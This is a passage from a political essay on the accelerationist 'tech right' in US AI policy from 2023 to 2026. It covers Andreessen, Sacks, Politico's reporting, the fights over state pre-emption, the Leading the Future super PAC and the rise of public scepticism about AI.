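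The history is a good corrective to Andreessen's manifesto, which presents institutions as corroded and as obstacles to progress. It doesn't show that he is wrong about regulation, though, since a government can pay for research and still leave companies alone. Pethokoukis, who defended the manifesto's economics, wants roughly that. Politico's stronger point was that the people who built the smartphone did not foresee what it would do to social life, and some technology leaders now complain about the results. If innovators are so bad at foreseeing the effects of their own products, their confidence that AI will turn out well is weak evidence that it will.

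The essay also described the investors changing sides. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and podcast host, was reportedly preparing to raise money for Trump, and much of the right-leaning tech world was starting to look like an arm of his campaign. By July, according to Semafor's *How Trump won, and Biden lost, part of Silicon Valley* (2024), Andreessen, Musk and Sacks were among Trump's prominent donors, though Silicon Valley had long backed Democrats.

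### Philanthropists and lobbyists

Politico had meanwhile been investigating money on the other side. In October 2023, its technology reporter Brendan Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies. One complaint about this reporting is that it made philanthropy look sinister, while Politico treated corporate lobbying as normal.

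This has some merit. A company that sells AI has a more obvious interest in weak rules than a charity has in strict ones, and outside groups funded congressional fellows long before AI became a concern. But a donor who pays the people advising senators has influence whatever his motives, and readers should know about it.

Bordelon's later work also counts against the complaint. In December 2023 he reported that companies including Google and Microsoft were helping to pay for AI fellows in the Senate through a science nonprofit. In May 2024 he reported that a new wave of industry lobbyists was gaining the upper hand in Washington over people who warned of catastrophe. He therefore asked the same question about both sides within two months, though someone who read only the October article would have had a distorted picture.

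Politico was also hard on the techno-optimists. *How the tech right wants to run America* (December 2024) opened with the claim that "a cabal of outsiders" was about to invade Washington. That description is at least as hostile as anything a reader could infer about a charity from a list of its grants. The article did acknowledge that Andreessen and his allies, unlike many rich people of an earlier generation, stated their demands openly in podcasts, posts and manifestos.

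### The tech right arrives

After the 2024 election, Politico called these people the tech right, meaning technology investors and founders who had allied with Republicans, largely over regulation. In the week of Trump's victory, Politico (2024) reported that they expected a bonanza of deregulation. Chau told the newsletter that "this whole narrative of trust and safety is just over". He also repeated a claim from a popular post on X that the driverless car company Waymo was doing real AI safety and that everything else was "just science fiction".

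Waymo is a good example of safety work. Engineers learn a great deal from cars on real roads, including from crashes, but nobody would be left to learn from an extinction.

Musk did not fit the picture of a united faction. He had done more than any other technology leader to return Trump to office, yet he had argued for regulating AI because it might endanger humanity. He opposed regulating it for bias. Musk, the most powerful member of the tech right, therefore agreed about existential risk with the people Andreessen had listed as enemies.

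Andreessen explained his own choice in December, on a podcast that Politico quoted. He said meetings with Biden administration officials in May had been "absolutely horrifying", and claimed they had told him they would close off AI development to smaller companies on safety grounds. The administration did not immediately respond to Politico's request for comment, so readers had only his version. As a venture capitalist, he had good reason to take such a threat seriously and to describe it in the most alarming terms.

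Large companies and start-ups were closer than their rivalry suggested. Before the election, Andreessen, his partner Ben Horowitz and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chairman, had published a joint post on policy for AI start-ups. They wrote that governments should regulate only when the benefits outweigh the costs, including the burden on start-ups. Most AI safety advocates could agree that the benefits should outweigh the costs. But they would count any reduction in the chance of extinction as a benefit, and by the arithmetic of the murder argument, even a very small reduction could outweigh a heavy regulatory burden.

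Politico also looked for cracks in the coalition and found several:

- JD Vance, the incoming vice president, supported the antitrust campaign against big technology companies, which many venture capitalists hated.
- Technology companies wanted more skilled immigrants, while much of Trump's movement wanted fewer immigrants of any kind.
- Trump liked tariffs, and Jeremiah Johnson, co-founder of a centre-left think tank, warned that a trade war would be bad for technology.

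These disagreements were real, but none was about AI itself, and the list did not include the possibility that ordinary voters would come to dislike the technology.

Neither article mentioned effective accelerationism by name. The coverage no longer included the movement's theories about entropy and post-human intelligence, only a familiar business agenda of cheap energy and light regulation. This made the tech right easier for Washington to understand, but it also hid the question of whether anyone in the new administration shared Verdon's indifference to the human species.

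### Power in the White House

Trump put Sacks in charge of AI and cryptocurrency policy at the White House. In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic, an AI company with close ties to the safety movement, of fear-mongering to get rules that would hurt start-ups. García Martínez had said much the same about big firms in general in 2023.

A writer for UnHerd judged that accelerationists had the most power over the White House's AI policy, though they "might understand the least about what's coming". The writer described national security hawks as a separate group with a clearer view of the future. Vance tried to hold the coalition together. The foreign policy scholar Walter Russell Mead recounts that Vance, speaking at a summit sponsored by Andreessen's firm, called himself "a proud member" of both the techno-optimists and the populist right. Steve Bannon, the best-known populist, wanted to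 drive Musk and his friends out of Trump's movement.

Politico's picture of techno-optimists as a faction was therefore accurate for appointments, but less accurate when the faction needed votes from people outside it.

### Trouble with Congress and the states

The accelerationists' most important request was pre-emption, a federal law that would stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove such a measure from a budget bill, but the White House kept trying. In November, Politico's *For Saudi Arabia data centers are the new oil* (2025) promised readers plenty of news about its efforts, including a possible executive order. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, had obtained a draft of the order, which would set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. A second attempt to pass pre-emption through Congress failed in early December, and Transformer ran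 a headline saying the industry was "fighting a losing battle".

Some of the resistance came from Republicans, which put the techno-optimist faction in an uncomfortable position. Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that the White House pressed a Republican state legislator in Utah to abandon a bill on AI transparency and children's safety.

The industry also put money into elections. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. The Information's *Politics and Policy* put its size at $125 million in June 2026 and named Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, among its funders. Accelerationists had cheered for Brockman during the 2023 crisis, when he lost his post alongside Altman. He was now funding a campaign with the firm of Marc Andreessen, their most famous supporter.

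The committee's first well-known target was Alex Bores, a New York assembly member running for Congress. Bores told Semafor that the group seemed to be "searching for a boogeyman" (*Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*). The attack gave him national publicity as the candidate the AI industry feared.

Within days of Semafor's interview with the group, the group's nonprofit arm was running advertisements with a much softer message than "You cannot stop the acceleration". It argued that lawmakers should set some AI standards to protect children and jobs while letting American companies win. The change may have been tactical, since a weak national standard could replace stricter state laws. Even so, the group evidently believed that policymakers would not respond to a plain demand for speed.

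Not everyone wanted Leading the Future's help, even in Silicon Valley, where an endorsement might have been expected to be welcome. In April 2026, a reporter called the office of Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from the heart of the region, to say that the group was about to endorse him. By June, according to The Information, Liccardo was trying to get the AI industry's money out of politics.

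### Were the accelerationists losing?

In *Failing the Future*, written about 15 months after Trump's inauguration, Anton Leicht argued that the tech right had managed little better than a draw in domestic politics. Its super PACs were supposed to frighten politicians, he wrote, but had provoked "anti-tech defiance" instead. With populist opposition to AI growing before the 2028 presidential primaries, he concluded that "accelerationism needs to moderate". Leicht wants to improve accelerationism, not end it, so he had little reason to exaggerate its failures.

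The mood among pro-Trump technologists had changed as well. After the first year of Trump's second term, a guest on The Argument's podcast described "a sense of embarrassment and a sense of retreat" among them. The magazine cautioned against expecting all of them to leave, because some, following the investor Peter Thiel, are sincerely hostile to established institutions. Populism attracted them, and losing a vote on AI regulation wouldn't change their minds.

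The White House was becoming less reliable too. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* described how the National Security Agency was using a new AI model to look for vulnerabilities in Microsoft's products, while officials had to consider that foreign governments might soon have something similar. Platformer expected the accelerationists' declining influence to lead to a push for wider export controls. This helped the security hawks, and it weakens Chau's line about science fiction, because officials did not have to accept Yudkowsky's arguments, or even read them, to see that a model that finds security holes could be dangerous in the wrong hands.

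Public opinion may have hurt the accelerationists more. They had promised a technology so useful that people would demand more of it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that by September 2026 most people found AI only modestly useful, while many of those building it worried that it could severely damage or destroy humanity. The laboratories were in "full panic" because they believed the public disliked AI and despised data centres. Chau's broad coalition had not appeared, and Andreessen could no longer claim that enemies of technology had invented the fear of extinction, since many of the people building AI shared it.
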